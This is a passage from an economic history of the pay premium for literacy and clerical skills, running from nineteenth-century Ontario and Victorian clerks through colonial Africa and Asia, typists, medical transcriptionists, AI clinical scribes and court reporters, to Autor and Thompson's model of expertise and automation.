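Graff studied what happened to people who could not read or write in a place where most people could. More than 90% of adults in Ontario were literate in the 1860s. In the towns of Hamilton, Kingston and London, 135 illiterate people held skilled jobs in 1861, and 44 held higher-ranking ones. They included masons, tailors, innkeepers and a watchmaker. Meanwhile, three-quarters of Hamilton's unskilled workers could read and write. Graff adds that most illiterate people were poor but most poor people were literate, although the second finding is almost inevitable when more than 90% of adults can read.

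Graff's most detailed evidence comes from the Hawkesbury Lumber Company, which cut and milled timber in the Ottawa valley. Its ledgers for 1887 to 1903 record the job and pay of 795 men, each of whom signed his contract or made a mark. About 52% signed. The table covers the 752 men whose monthly pay is known.

| Monthly pay | Men | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|
| $1–10 | 12 | 25% |
| $11–20 | 298 | 43% |
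| $21–30 | 341 | 49% |
| $31–40 | 48 | 90% |
| $41–50 | 40 | 73% |
| Over $50 | 13 | 77% |

Graff concludes that literacy at Hawkesbury was strongly related to a man's occupation but only very weakly to his pay. All 27 clerks could sign and none of the seven ironworkers could, yet skilled manual workers earned more than the office staff. Men who could not sign were also more likely to have a second, higher rate of pay written into their contracts, usually because they did different jobs in different seasons.

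The figures in the table are consistent with a larger effect than Graff describes. About 22% of the men who signed earned more than $30 a month, compared with 5% of those who made a mark. If each man earned the midpoint of his pay band, those who signed averaged about $26 and the others about $22, a gap of nearly a fifth, which is hard to call very little. It isn't a true skill premium, though, because the ledgers don't give the men's ages and most of the workforce was French Canadian, a group that may have been at a disadvantage for other reasons.

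Employers in Massachusetts had reported similar gaps half a century earlier. In 1842 Horace Mann, secretary of the state's Board of Education, asked manufacturers whether educated workers were worth more to them. One replied that employees who could sign their names earned on average about 27% more than those who could not, and another put the difference at 18.5%. Mann announced a gain of 50%, apparently the average of two other figures that compared the best-paid literate workers with the worst-paid illiterate ones. Graff points out that averaging the 27% and 18.5% figures gives only 23%. The historian Maris Vinovskis thought a primary education probably raised productivity by 10 to 20%.

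Part of this may have been payment for good behaviour. Mann's manufacturers praised educated workers for being punctual, orderly and less likely to cause trouble in a dispute, and English employers made similar remarks to parliamentary inquiries. After five years of lessons, a child was used to keeping hours and taking instructions, which a factory owner might value even if nobody in the factory had to read.

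### The Victorian clerk

Clerks are a better test of whether the premium fell, because nobody could do their work without reading and writing. The usual account, which the sociologist David Lockwood set out in 1958, is that clerks' position declined. Cohn summarises this account in *The Process of Occupational Sex-Typing* before disputing it. In this account, the early Victorian clerk worked beside the owner of a small firm and was in effect training to become a manager. As firms grew, they divided office work into simple routines, bought machines and hired women at lower pay. By the twentieth century, most clerks were semi-skilled employees with little prospect of promotion. The spread of schooling fits this account well, since it would have given employers many more applicants to choose from.

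The historian Gregory Anderson found that many Victorian clerks had never been so fortunate. Small firms often went bankrupt, unemployment was a constant problem, and some clerks escaped it only by taking marginal jobs and living in poverty. Below them were the copyists, temporary workers whom firms paid by the piece to copy letters, address receipts and make entries in ledgers. They needed little beyond literacy and neat handwriting. Like the notaries under Diocletian, they did the trade's low-paid work, and they had no job security. Cohn argues that much of the decline Lockwood and others described came from comparing the best-placed clerks of the nineteenth century with ordinary office workers of the twentieth.

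Cohn also thinks the changing meaning of "clerk" misled them. A Victorian clerk could be almost anyone in an office. In the Post Office's staff books, the term covered everyone above a copyist and below a department director. Later generations called many of the senior people accountants, administrators or managers. If the best-paid clerks get a new title, the average pay of those still called clerks falls even though nobody earns less.

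Salary records show no general fall in what clerks could buy. Surveys from 1909–10 and 1929–30 suggest that men's salaries roughly kept up with prices and that women's rose considerably. On the Great Western Railway, average office pay, including managers' as well as clerks', more than doubled in real terms between 1870 and 1933. In London, male clerks' salaries appear to have risen between 1870 and 1914, their chances of promotion remained good, and plenty of young men still wanted the work. The London evidence, which includes clerks' diaries, interviews with former clerks and the staff records of large banks, probably leans towards people with secure jobs at good employers, and copyists on piece rates left fewer records.

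However, most British workers' real wages rose substantially over the same decades, so a clerk whose salary doubled between 1870 and 1933 may have gained little or nothing relative to a labourer. Cohn's figures for the Post Office suggest that gains were uneven. Between 1876 and 1931, real pay more than tripled in the telegraph offices and more than doubled in the sorting offices, but it rose only slightly in the accounts department, the money order department and the office that returned undelivered letters. Staff in those last three very likely fell behind other workers. The slow growth in their pay was partly due to the hiring of women, whom the Post Office could pay less than men for the same work.

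None of these sources compares clerks' pay with labourers' pay year by year, so the size of any fall in the premium is uncertain. Ordinary clerks probably lost part of their pay advantage over manual workers while their own living standards improved. The copyists, who had few skills besides writing, had never earned much more than manual workers.

### Clerks and carpenters in Africa and Asia

*What about the race between education and technology in the Global South?* (Frankema and van Waijenburg, 2023) provides the missing comparison for Africa and Asia, using wages from 50 economies between about 1870 and 2010. Its colonial-era wages for clerks are those of local men in entry-level jobs at government post and telegraph departments, where the work was fairly similar across colonies. The table shows the average premium over an unskilled worker's wage, with the earliest figures from around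 1900 and the latest from the late twentieth century.

| Region | Clerks, earliest | Clerks, latest | Carpenters, earliest | Carpenters, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Africa | 266% | 86% | 207% | 44% |
| French Africa | 417% | 93% | 329% | 68% |
| South and Southeast Asia | 393% | 43% | 143% | 47% |

An entry-level clerk in South or Southeast Asia therefore went from earning almost five times an unskilled wage to earning less than one and a half times as much. Earlier, in the mid-nineteenth century, clerks in Calcutta earned around ten times an unskilled wage, although they may have been more senior, and upper castes may have kept the better clerical jobs for themselves.

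Colonial governments and trading companies needed people who could read, write and calculate, but very few local people had been to school. In 1900 the average working-age man had 0.08 years of primary schooling in what is now Ghana and 0.22 years in India. Employers therefore brought in people from elsewhere. The headmaster of a school in Baroda, in western India, lived on 250 rupees a month and could earn about 600 teaching in Uganda. By 2000 the averages had reached 4.4 years in Ghana and 3.7 in India. Demand for clerks and bank tellers also grew enormously over the century, so their pay premium over unskilled workers could fall only if the supply of suitable people grew even faster, or if something else raised unskilled pay.

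Carpenters' premiums fell too, which complicates the explanation, because carpentry can be learned without much reading. In French Africa the ratio of a clerk's wage to an unskilled wage dropped by 63%, and the ratio for carpenters dropped by 61%. In British Africa carpenters lost slightly more than clerks. Something that affected all skilled work must have been important in both regions. South and Southeast Asia was the only region where clerks lost much more than carpenters, 71% against 40%. That gap is what one would expect if the spread of literacy had an effect of its own.

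The end of forced labour under colonial governments may help explain the fall in skill premiums. Forced labour had held unskilled pay below what employers would otherwise have had to offer, so every skilled wage looked high by comparison. When such schemes ended, premiums would have fallen even if nobody had learned anything new. Schools may also account for part of the fall among carpenters, since many mission schools taught carpentry alongside reading and writing. Before that, African craftsmen had mostly trained their own relatives. A father might teach one or two sons in his lifetime, while a master who took on two outside apprentices every three years would train twenty people in thirty years.

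Frankema and van Waijenburg argue that premiums could not have fallen so far and so widely without mass education. Their statistical test only partly supports this. Within countries, premiums were lower in periods when more people had been to school. But in a shorter account of the work, they report that the relationship disappears once they allow for changes that affected all the countries at the same time. Countries where schooling grew unusually fast in a given period did not see unusually fast drops in the premium. Frankema and van Waijenburg reasonably blame the data, because years of primary schooling are a poor measure of the number of trained carpenters, and official figures missed many informal schools and apprenticeships. The case for schooling therefore rests mainly on the long-term fall in premiums as schooling spread, which coincided with other changes in the twentieth century.

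Lower skill premiums made it cheaper to build a railway or run an office, but they also gave people less reason to stay at school. A family gains less from paying secondary-school fees if a clerk earns only slightly more than a labourer. When the premium is low at home, a trained person also gains more by moving to a country where the skill is still scarce.

### What reading earns today

Employers in rich countries still pay more to people who read and calculate well. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tested adults in 31 countries and economies in 2022 and 2023. In its *Employment Outlook 2026*, Lassébie, Navarro-Palau and Tusz compared people with the same years of education and similar backgrounds. Those who scored one standard deviation higher in numeracy (roughly the distance from the middle of the population to the top sixth) had 11% higher wages on average. Higher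 literacy scores also went with higher wages. The link between numeracy and wages has barely changed since the previous round of tests about a decade earlier.

Much of the gain comes from getting into a better occupation. Among people in the same occupation, the numeracy advantage was 7%, and it was still about 5% in elementary occupations such as cleaning and labouring.

IZA World of Labor's *What is the economic value of literacy and numeracy?* gives a higher figure of about 20%, also from the OECD tests. Lassébie and colleagues adjust for more differences in people's characteristics and jobs, which probably explains much of the gap. Either figure could partly reflect other abilities that employers value, since people who read well tend to have them. British studies that followed people from childhood can remove some of this effect by adjusting for test scores at ages five to seven. Among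 people aged 34 in 2004, one standard deviation of literacy was still associated with about 14% higher pay, and one of numeracy with about 11%.

This is consistent with literacy having become a baseline skill, because the OECD tests measure much more than a marriage register did. Almost every adult in these countries can sign a form, and employers pay nothing extra for it. The tests require people to find information in a long document, ignore what is irrelevant and draw conclusions from a table. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* reports that pay rises most steeply between Levels 2 and 3 of the five numbered literacy levels, both well above the ability to read a simple sentence. Employers now pay extra for kinds of reading that many people still find difficult.

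Adults with low skills earn less and are more likely to be outside the labor force, as would be expected if literacy and numeracy are baseline skills. The OECD counts 31% of adults as having low skills because they score at or below Level 1 in literacy or numeracy. They typically struggle to fill in basic forms or to find one plainly stated fact in a short text. They earn an average of $20.50 an hour, compared with $25.50 for adults at Levels 2 and 3. About 30% are neither working nor looking for work, compared with 19% of the middle group. Age and migration explain some of this difference, but a significant gap remains in 27 of the 31 countries after adjusting for them. Being out of work can also erode skills, so low skills are not the whole reason for the gap.

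Illiterate workers had more ways to get by in the nineteenth century than they did once nearly everyone could read. Casual workers in Victorian London found jobs by talking to people in pubs and walking round the yards. In the 1860s a workers' society in Lawrence, Massachusetts, replaced the account books in its store with coloured cards, white for fifty cents and blue for a dollar, so that neither staff nor members had to read numbers. Employers have little reason to make such arrangements when nearly every applicant can read. As literacy spread, illiteracy probably became a greater disadvantage, even though the reward for being literate shrank.

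IZA World of Labor expects that today's premium would also shrink if everyone reached a high standard, because part of it reflects scarcity. Comparisons between countries partly support this. In the first round of tests, adults who scored one standard deviation higher in numeracy earned 12% more in Finland, where few adults have low skills, and 28% more in the United States, where many do. Poland is an exception. Almost half of its adults have low skills, yet those in the middle group earn only 8% more than they do, the smallest gap of any country in the survey. The OECD thinks that how each country sets wages and what kinds of jobs it has probably also affect how much employers pay for skill.

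## Shorthand, typing and transcription, from 1890 to speech recognition

By the 1890s most adults in Britain and the United States could write, but only the few who had learned shorthand could write as fast as people talk. Shorthand systems, such as the one Isaac Pitman published in England in 1837, replace the letters of a word with short strokes that stand for its sounds. A trained writer could take down more than 100 words a minute, several times the speed of ordinary handwriting. Newspapers and courts hired shorthand writers to record speeches and testimony, and businesses hired them to take letters from dictation.

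Taking shorthand notes was quicker than turning them into ordinary text afterward for other people to read. If a manager dictated for ten minutes at 100 words a minute, writing out the 1,000 words by hand at 25 words a minute would take another 40 minutes. Typing them at 50 words a minute would take 20, and carbon paper between the sheets would produce extra copies in the same time.

Law copyists had kept their work after Gutenberg because lawyers needed only one or two copies of each document, too few to justify printing. The typewriter, which Remington began selling in the 1870s, competed with handwriting for this work. In 1895, the *Girl's Own Paper* called law copying "An Extinct Industry" in a piece listed in *The Victorian Working World*, an online index of old magazine articles. The magazine also described the working life of typists that year.

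Typing was also easier to learn away from the office. Goldin (1980) argues in *The Historical Evolution of Female Earnings Functions and Occupations* that before the typewriter, clerks learned much of their work on the job, in ways that suited one firm. Employers therefore wanted people who would stay for years. Once firms everywhere used similar machines, schools could teach typing for use in any office.

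Private commercial schools sold such courses, and public high schools soon taught the same subjects for free. In the nineteenth century, American high schools mainly prepared pupils for college, with plenty of Latin and rhetoric (Goldin, 1998, *Egalitarianism and the Returns to Education*). From around 1900 they added typing, shorthand and accounting for pupils who would go straight to work. Some states, such as Iowa in 1913, also made school districts pay for pupils who had to attend high school in a neighbouring district. Taxpayers now covered much of the cost that Mill had blamed for keeping educated work scarce, although families still gave up their children's wages. The share of 17-year-olds who graduated from high school rose from 6% in 1900 to 30% in 1930 (Goldin and Katz, 2000, *Education and Income in the Early Twentieth Century*).

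### Office pay after the high schools expanded

In 1890 ordinary American office workers, whose jobs generally required a high-school diploma, earned almost twice as much as production workers, but by the late 1920s they earned only about one and a half times as much. *The Decline of Non-Competing Groups* (Goldin and Katz, 1995) attributes most of the change to the spread of high-school education. The ratio of high-school graduates to everyone else rose by 16% between 1890 and 1910, by 40% between 1910 and 1920, and by 50% between 1920 and 1930.

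The supply and demand formula gives a rough idea of what happened to demand. The three increases multiply to 1.16 × 1.40 × 1.50 = 2.44, so relative supply rose by 144%. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1.6 and constant demand, the logarithm of the wage ratio would have fallen by ln(2.44)/1.6 = 0.56. That would have cut the ratio from 2 to about 1.15. Since it fell only to about 1.5, relative demand must have grown as well:

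change in D = ln(2.44) − 1.6 × ln(2/1.5) = 0.89 − 0.46 = 0.43

An increase of 0.43 in logarithmic units is a rise of about 54%.

This is only an illustration, because the σ of 1.6 comes from comparing college graduates with high-school graduates, while the wage ratio compares office workers with factory workers, some of whom had been to high school. With σ = 2, Goldin and Katz's estimate for high-school graduates and dropouts before 1950, demand grew by 37%. With σ = 4, demand would have had to shrink by 23% to produce the actual fall in pay, which is hard to believe in decades when large corporations, department stores and mail-order firms were all hiring office staff.

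Goldin gives separate ratios for men and women, mostly from surveys of large cities. Each figure in the table is office pay divided by the pay of production workers of the same sex.

| Years | Male office workers | Female office workers | Male office workers and supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1890–95 | 1.69 | 1.89 | 2.39 |
| 1909–14 | 1.67 | 2.01 | 2.35 |
| 1919 | 1.20 | 1.53 | 1.82 |
| 1923–29 | 1.11 | 1.48 | 1.62 |
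| 1939 | 1.15 | 1.56 | 1.66 |

Most of the fall happened during the First World War, which raised unskilled pay throughout the economy. Factory labourers earned 50% as much as skilled factory workers in 1914 and 58% as much in 1919, but by 1926 they were back to 51%. Office workers never regained their old advantage, which Goldin attributes to a lasting change in the supply of educated workers.

However, the timing does not fit the formula very well. Relative supply grew fastest in the 1920s, when the ratio hardly moved, and its steepest fall took only about five years. Custom may have kept office pay high, as Mill suspected it did for clerks in his own time. The war could have broken that custom, and with the new graduates available, employers would not have had to restore it.

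Goldin also considers whether office machines had made the work easier, so that employers no longer needed such able people. Typists are a useful test because their machines changed little between 1895 and 1925. Female typists and stenographers (shorthand writers who also typed) earned 2.1 times as much as female production workers in 1895 and 1.64 times as much in 1926. For men, the ratio fell from 1.64 to 1.32, and then to 1.1 by 1939. Bookkeepers, who now used calculating machines instead of adding long columns in their heads, saw a similar fall. Simplification therefore cannot be the main reason for these falls, although machines did help employers give ordinary office staff a wider range of work.

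Immigration restrictions in the 1920s had a smaller effect. They reduced the number of new unskilled workers, which accounts for about one-eighth of the rise in the relative supply of educated workers. The ratio also fell partly because factory workers became better educated. Office workers had about four more years of schooling than production workers before 1920 and nearer three afterwards, so the later ratio reflected the reward for a smaller difference in education.

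Britain is a useful comparison because it had typewriters at the same time but expanded its secondary schools decades later. Goldin notes that British clerical workers' pay advantage fell sharply in the 1950s, after the Education Act of 1944 made secondary schooling free. If typewriters had caused the fall, it should have come much sooner.

High school remained a good investment for Americans despite this. Among young men in Iowa in 1915, each year of high school was associated with about 12% higher earnings. The return was lower by 1940 but still substantial.

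### Women enter the office

The number of American women in clerical work rose from 124,000 in 1890 to 2.24 million in 1930, according to Goldin's 1980 paper, while the number in manufacturing rose from 1.03 million to 1.89 million. Women's share of clerical workers rose from 15% to 52%. Women in clerical work earned 1.75 times as much as women in manufacturing at the start of this period and 1.27 times as much at the end. These ratios come from manufacturing censuses and are lower than those in the table above, but they fell by a similar proportion.

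In 1930, the economist Paul Douglas offered three explanations for the fall in clerical pay. The work might have come to require less education. Clerks might have earned extra because few people had the training, until commercial schools trained more. Or the average might have fallen because women, whom employers paid less, had replaced men. Goldin rules out the last explanation as a main cause, because women's pay in offices also fell relative to women's pay in factories. She also doubts the first, because relative pay kept falling long after women had replaced the old male clerks. She finds some merit in the second, but thinks the cost of training explains most of the original gap.

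Her model asks how much an office job had to pay in 1890 for a young woman to choose it over factory work. A factory worker started at 15, earned $221 in her first year, got raises of about 6% a year, and left to marry at 25. An office worker spent three years training, started at 18, got raises of about 3.4% a year, and also left at 25. With C as the office worker's starting salary and a 5% yearly discount on future money, the two choices are worth the same when

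$221 × ∫₀¹⁰ e^((0.06 − 0.05)t) dt = e^(−0.15) × C × ∫₀⁷ e^((0.034 − 0.05)t) dt

The left side of the equation is the value of ten years of factory pay, and the right side is the value of seven years of office pay, reduced because it starts three years later. Solving it gives a starting office salary of about $407, or 1.84 times the factory worker's. Averaged over women with different amounts of experience, the ratio is about 1.65, close to the 1.75 that Goldin found in the 1890 data. Office workers' higher pay therefore mostly made up for the cost of their training.

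The required ratio would fall if parents came to value school for its own sake, as they might when incomes rose. If a year of high school was worth $75 to a family apart from any effect on wages, the average required ratio would drop to about 1.49, and at $100 it would drop to 1.45. Both dollar values are guesses about what parents thought, and neither brings the required ratio down to the actual 1.27.

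Office work also suited women who expected to leave a job and return later. Goldin estimated from a 1940 survey of 724 female office workers in Philadelphia that each year at home reduced later pay by only 1.8%. Factory pay rose quickly at first but peaked after about 15 years. The share of female clerical workers who were married rose from 4% in 1890 to 19% in 1930.

The same survey suggests that typing and shorthand had become ordinary skills. Among women with office jobs, those who had taken a commercial course in high school earned about 4% more than those who had not, but given the margin of error, the true difference could have been zero. Each year at a business school, however, was associated with nearly 5% higher pay.

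The spread of office skills helped many of the people who acquired them, even as it lowered the pay premium. In 1939, a woman who would otherwise have worked in a factory could still earn about 50% more in an office. Male office workers had once earned about two-thirds more than male production workers, but by 1939 they earned only 15% more. None of these sources tracks the same clerks over time, so it is unclear how many of the men working in 1890 moved to better jobs before their pay advantage shrank.

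### Dictating machines and word processors

The next change came from dictating machines, which became standard office equipment between about 1910 and 1930. A manager could record a letter at any time, and a typist could type it without knowing shorthand, because the recording could be stopped and replayed. The machines may have contributed to the fall in stenographers' pay, but many employers went on dictating to a person for decades.

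Word processors reduced the amount of typing. Adding a paragraph to the second page of a ten-page report could mean retyping nine pages on a typewriter, but only typing the new paragraph on a word processor. Mistakes were also easy to correct, so speed and accuracy mattered less and managers could type their own letters. By then many had already learned to use a keyboard. Typing was becoming a basic skill in office work while the separate job of typist was disappearing.

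The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US government agency for job and pay data, publishes figures on typists, court reporters, and medical transcriptionists, who turn doctors' recordings into written reports. Each of these occupations does part of the old shorthand writer's job. The early figures for typists and medical transcriptionists are from the agency's *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* (2001) and *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*.

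| Occupation | Jobs, early 2000s | Jobs, latest | Median pay, early 2000s | Median pay, 2025 | Pay change after inflation (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word processors and typists | 257,020 (2000) | 40,400 (2025) | $24,710 (2000) | $49,280 | +8% |
| Medical transcriptionists | 99,160 (2002) | 42,000 (2025) | $27,140 (2002) | $40,410 | −16% |
| Court reporters and captioners | 16,200 (2003) | 12,390 (2023) | $42,720 (2004) | $72,420 | +1% |

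The 2025 job counts for typists and transcriptionists include self-employed people and the earlier counts do not, so the actual declines were probably somewhat larger than these figures show. Both counts for court reporters leave out the self-employed.

About 84% of typists' jobs disappeared in 25 years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* counted 96,330 jobs, and its 2021 survey counted 41,930. The decline has slowed since then. A separate household survey, published in FRED's *Employed full time* series, shows a rise from 23,000 full-time typists in 2021 to 48,000 in 2025, but it finds so few typists that much of the rise could be chance. The Bureau expects another 34% of the jobs to disappear by 2035, the steepest fall in its *Fastest declining occupations* table.

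Yet the typists who remain earn nearly as much as the median American worker, who made $50,980 in 2025, and their pay has risen slightly faster than prices. These figures don't show that automation left typists unharmed. Employers probably cut the simplest and worst-paid typing jobs first, which would raise the average among those left, and people still called typists may now do a good deal of other office work. The survey also covers only people who still have the job, so finding out what happened to the other 200,000 or so would require different data.

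### Medical transcription

Medical transcriptionists kept their jobs longer than typists did because they had to know medical terms and abbreviations, and a mistake in a patient's record could be dangerous. In 2002 they still used a headset and a foot pedal that controlled the recording. Most worked directly for general hospitals, which employed 39,140 of them, or doctors' offices, which employed 34,480. Outside business support firms employed 11,890.

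By 2025 the total had fallen by more than half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Medical Transcriptionists* profile puts 11% of the jobs, about 4,600, in hospitals, which had lost almost 90% of theirs. Doctors' offices had about 16,400. Support firms, in a slightly broader category that includes temporary-help agencies, had about 12,600, roughly as many as before. Hospitals had cut their own transcriptionists much faster than the work had disappeared. Some of the work also went to transcriptionists abroad, whom the American figures do not count.

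The move to outside firms is associated with lower pay. In 2002, transcriptionists at support firms earned 4% less on average than those in hospitals. In 2025, their median pay was $33,280, 29% less than the $46,750 in hospitals. Hospitals may have kept their most experienced people for the hardest reports, so outsourcing may not have caused the whole gap. But outsourcing is still a plausible reason why transcriptionists' pay fell behind prices while typists' pay did not.

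In most workplaces, speech recognition software now produces a first draft, and the transcriptionist corrects it while listening to the recording. Some employers pay by volume, so whether a transcriptionist benefits from the software depends on the rate. Suppose correcting a draft takes half as long as typing the report from scratch. If the employer also pays half as much per report, the transcriptionist earns the same per hour as before and the employer keeps the savings. The total hours of work also fall unless the number of reports doubles.

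The Bureau expects jobs to fall by only 4% in total between 2025 and 2035, although they fell by nearly 4% a year between 2002 and 2025. The Bureau itself notes that new software lets doctors document visits as they happen, without a transcriptionist. It is hard to see why the decline should nearly stop as that software improves.

### AI note-taking in clinics

The newest tools, often called ambient AI scribes, record the conversation between doctor and patient and draft the medical note. The doctor checks the draft and does not need to dictate anything. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, a press release about one of the first randomised trials of these tools, describes them as already in use at thousands of American healthcare facilities.

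That trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025), randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use a rival product called Nabla, or carry on as usual. Over two months, doctors with Nabla cut their note-writing time by 9.5% compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). Doctors with DAX showed no significant change. Doctors in both AI groups reported a lighter workload but said the notes occasionally contained errors that mattered clinically.

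Doctors used the tools in only about 30% of visits, so the time saved in those visits was probably more than 9.5%. If Nabla saved time only in the visits where doctors used it, it cut note-writing time in them by about a third. But doctors may have picked the visits where it helped most, so using it in every visit might not save a third overall. The trial ended in January 2025, so its results may understate what later versions can do.

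A longer, non-randomised study found a similar average. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* summarises more than two years of data from five American hospitals. Clinicians who adopted the tools spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation, a 10% reduction, and saw half an extra patient a week. These figures imply that documentation had been taking them more than two and a half hours a day.

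The time saved on notes is much greater in simulated visits. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, AI note-taking cut the share of a visit spent on notes from 36.3% to 11.2%, a 69% fall, but did not make visits significantly shorter. The tool was on in every simulated visit in the AI group, whereas doctors in real clinics often leave it off.

A second, smaller randomised trial, at the University of Wisconsin, gave the software to 66 clinicians in three waves of 22, according to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*. Consultant360, a medical news site, reports that they felt less exhausted but not significantly more fulfilled. Afshar and Baumann (2026) disclose in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* that the hospital and the National Institutes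 of Health funded the trial, with no money from the software company. The funding matters because much of the other research concerns a few commercial products. The 2026 review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* rates the evidence for time savings as low-certainty.

These studies measure doctors' time rather than transcriptionists' jobs. Where doctors already type their own notes, AI takes over work from the highest-paid staff, and either doctors spend less time on paperwork or their employers get extra visits. The jobs more at risk are those of human scribes, whom some hospitals hire to sit with doctors and write the notes. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites, for comparison, a programme at two emergency departments where human scribes cut doctors' documentation time by 36%. AI saved much less time on average in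 the real clinics, but a hospital has to pay a scribe for every hour. By the reasoning behind the one-cent page, software that saves less time could still replace the scribe if it costs much less.

### Why court reporting lasted

Court reporters still do the work of Victorian shorthand writers, although many now use a stenotype, a machine that writes a whole word or syllable when the operator presses several keys at once. Their number has fallen, but much less than the number of typists. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, November 2003* counted 16,200 employees, and its 2023 survey counted 12,390, a fall of 24%. Part of the fall may reflect a move into freelance work, since about a quarter of court reporters and captioners now work for themselves. Median pay has kept up with inflation since 2004, and in 2025 it was $72,420, 42% above the median for all American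 jobs.

Part of the reason is that court reporters do more than take down words. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Court Reporters and Simultaneous Captioners* profile lists identifying who is speaking, noting gestures, and asking a witness to repeat something inaudible among their duties. With only a recording, someone may not discover that a word is missing until after the witness has left. Judges and lawyers also rely on the transcript as the official record, so one wrong word can matter far more than in a business letter. Paying a reporter adds little to the cost of a trial and gives the court a person who is responsible for the record's accuracy.

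Rules also give court reporters a protection that copyists did not have against the printing press. Many states require a licence or professional certificate, which candidates earn by passing a written test and a test of speed and accuracy. Training usually takes two or three years. These requirements limit the number of reporters and can slow a court's switch to recordings, even when recordings would be good enough.

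Pay differences within the occupation suggest that the courts matter a great deal to what reporters earn. In 2024, reporters and captioners who worked for local governments earned a median of $75,150, and those who worked for states earned $74,660. At business support firms the median was $51,290, nearly a third less than in local government. Some workers at these firms do different work or have less experience, but fast stenotype operators evidently do not earn high salaries everywhere.

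The Bureau projects no change in the number of jobs between 2024 and 2034. It expects that courts will still need people to check and edit digitally produced transcripts, if their budgets allow. The forecast covers the whole occupation, not just stenography, because the official category already includes people who run digital recorders. Someone who monitors a recorder and corrects a draft may still be called a court reporter without two years of stenotype practice, and employers would then have less reason to pay a premium for speed.

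Captioning has given some reporters another use for their skills. Captioners type speech as people talk, for television viewers or for students who are deaf. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Captioning and court reporting in the 21st century* (2006) counted them together with court reporters. Federal rules that require captions on television support demand for the work. Captioners are probably easier to replace with speech recognition than court reporters are, because the rules require broadcasters to provide captions, whereas a court may require a licensed reporter.

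## Bookkeepers, stock clerks and taxi drivers after computers

Bookkeepers, like typists, lost much of their daily work to computers, but those who remained earned much more. Between 1980 and 2018 the number of American bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour. Over the same period, the number of stock and inventory clerks, who keep track of goods in shops and warehouses, rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Stock clerks earned 9% more than bookkeepers in 1980, but by 2018 bookkeepers earned 46% more.

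Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect of computers on bookkeepers and stock clerks depended on which tasks the computers took over. Both jobs contained a lot of routine work, which follows rules a programmer can write down. For bookkeepers, this was mostly the easy part of the job. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) explains that accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic but left people to deal with accounts that did not match. Stock clerks' routine work was the harder part of their job. Scanners and inventory systems took over the tracking and pricing calculations that had required training, and left mainly counting and shelving.

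Suppose a bookkeeper spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week copying entries into a ledger and 10 hours working out why accounts disagree. If software does the copying, the bookkeeper can spend all 40 hours on the disagreements and do as much of that work as four people did before. Now suppose a stock clerk spends 10 hours calculating prices and stock levels and 30 hours counting and shelving boxes. If a scanner does the calculations, anyone who can count and lift can do the job, and the clerk has to compete with all of them.

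How hard a task is depends on who is doing it. Proofreading is a minor chore for a professor but one of an editorial assistant's main skills, so software that proofreads well could help the professor and hurt the assistant.

### Expertise as a barrier to entry

In Autor and Thompson's model, each worker has a level of expertise e between 0 and 1, and each expert task has a difficulty t on the same scale. A worker can do an expert task only if e is at least as high as t, so more expert workers can do everything that less expert workers can. Occupation φ contains all the expert tasks with difficulty from 0 up to φ, along with generic tasks that anyone can do, such as greeting customers. Whoever takes the job must do every task in it that machines don't do, so a single hard task can keep most people out.

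Machines take over the easiest expert tasks first and work upward. Once they can do everything up to difficulty I, a worker can enter an occupation if

φ ≤ max(e, I)

Suppose I rises from 0.3 to 0.4. An occupation at 0.35 loses its last expert task, so anyone can now do the job. Newcomers enter, and its pay drops to that of ordinary work. An occupation at 0.5 still has tasks that few people can do. Its workers can concentrate on those while machines cheaply do the rest, so each worker produces and earns more. If I later reaches 0.5, their pay drops too. In this model, automation raises an occupation's pay until machines can do its hardest task, and then pay falls suddenly.

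Automation can take over the harder parts of a job before the easy ones. Autor and Thompson's essay cites Amazon's warehouses, where inventory systems first removed much of the thinking. In 2013 an undercover worker there reported that "we don't think for ourselves." Amazon now plans to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots, and the remaining jobs could become more technical and better paid. That would reverse the earlier change, but it is still a forecast.

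Autor and Thompson's model explains the stock clerks better than the bookkeepers. They say that fewer people qualified as bookkeepers once the easy tasks had gone, but anyone who could do all of a bookkeeper's tasks in 1980 could still do the hard ones afterward. In the formal model, employment in such an occupation stays constant and falls only relative to occupations that have become easier to enter, so the model does not predict the loss of half a million jobs. The explanation fits better if many clerks in 1980 did only the simple entries and could not do the rest. That is plausible in a large office, but the model assumes that everyone in an occupation does all its tasks.

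Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of bookkeepers may instead have fallen because businesses needed only so much bookkeeping. If software doubled what each bookkeeper could do and businesses wanted only 37% more bookkeeping, they would need 1.37/2 = 0.685 times as many bookkeepers, a fall of 31.5%, which matches the actual one. They rule this out in the model by assuming that buyers respond strongly to lower prices. The data cover jobs, pay and tasks but not how much bookkeeping businesses bought, so they cannot show whether the assumption is right.

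Saturated demand alone would not explain why pay rose, since a surplus of bookkeepers should push pay down. But average pay could still rise if the worst-paid jobs disappeared first, as probably happened with typists. Autor and Thompson tried to estimate how much of the rise came from higher pay for the same kind of worker and how much from a change in who held the job. Their estimates suggest that both contributed but are too imprecise to show how much. So the 39% rise in average pay does not mean that a typical bookkeeper working in 1980 got a 39% raise.

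Some of the contrast with stock clerks may not be due to computers. Most bookkeepers were women and most stock clerks were men. Autor and Thompson's figures imply that women's real hourly pay rose by roughly 40% between 1980 and 2018 and men's by about 16%. Anything that narrowed the gender pay gap would have helped bookkeepers more than stock clerks.

### Measuring expertise by rare words

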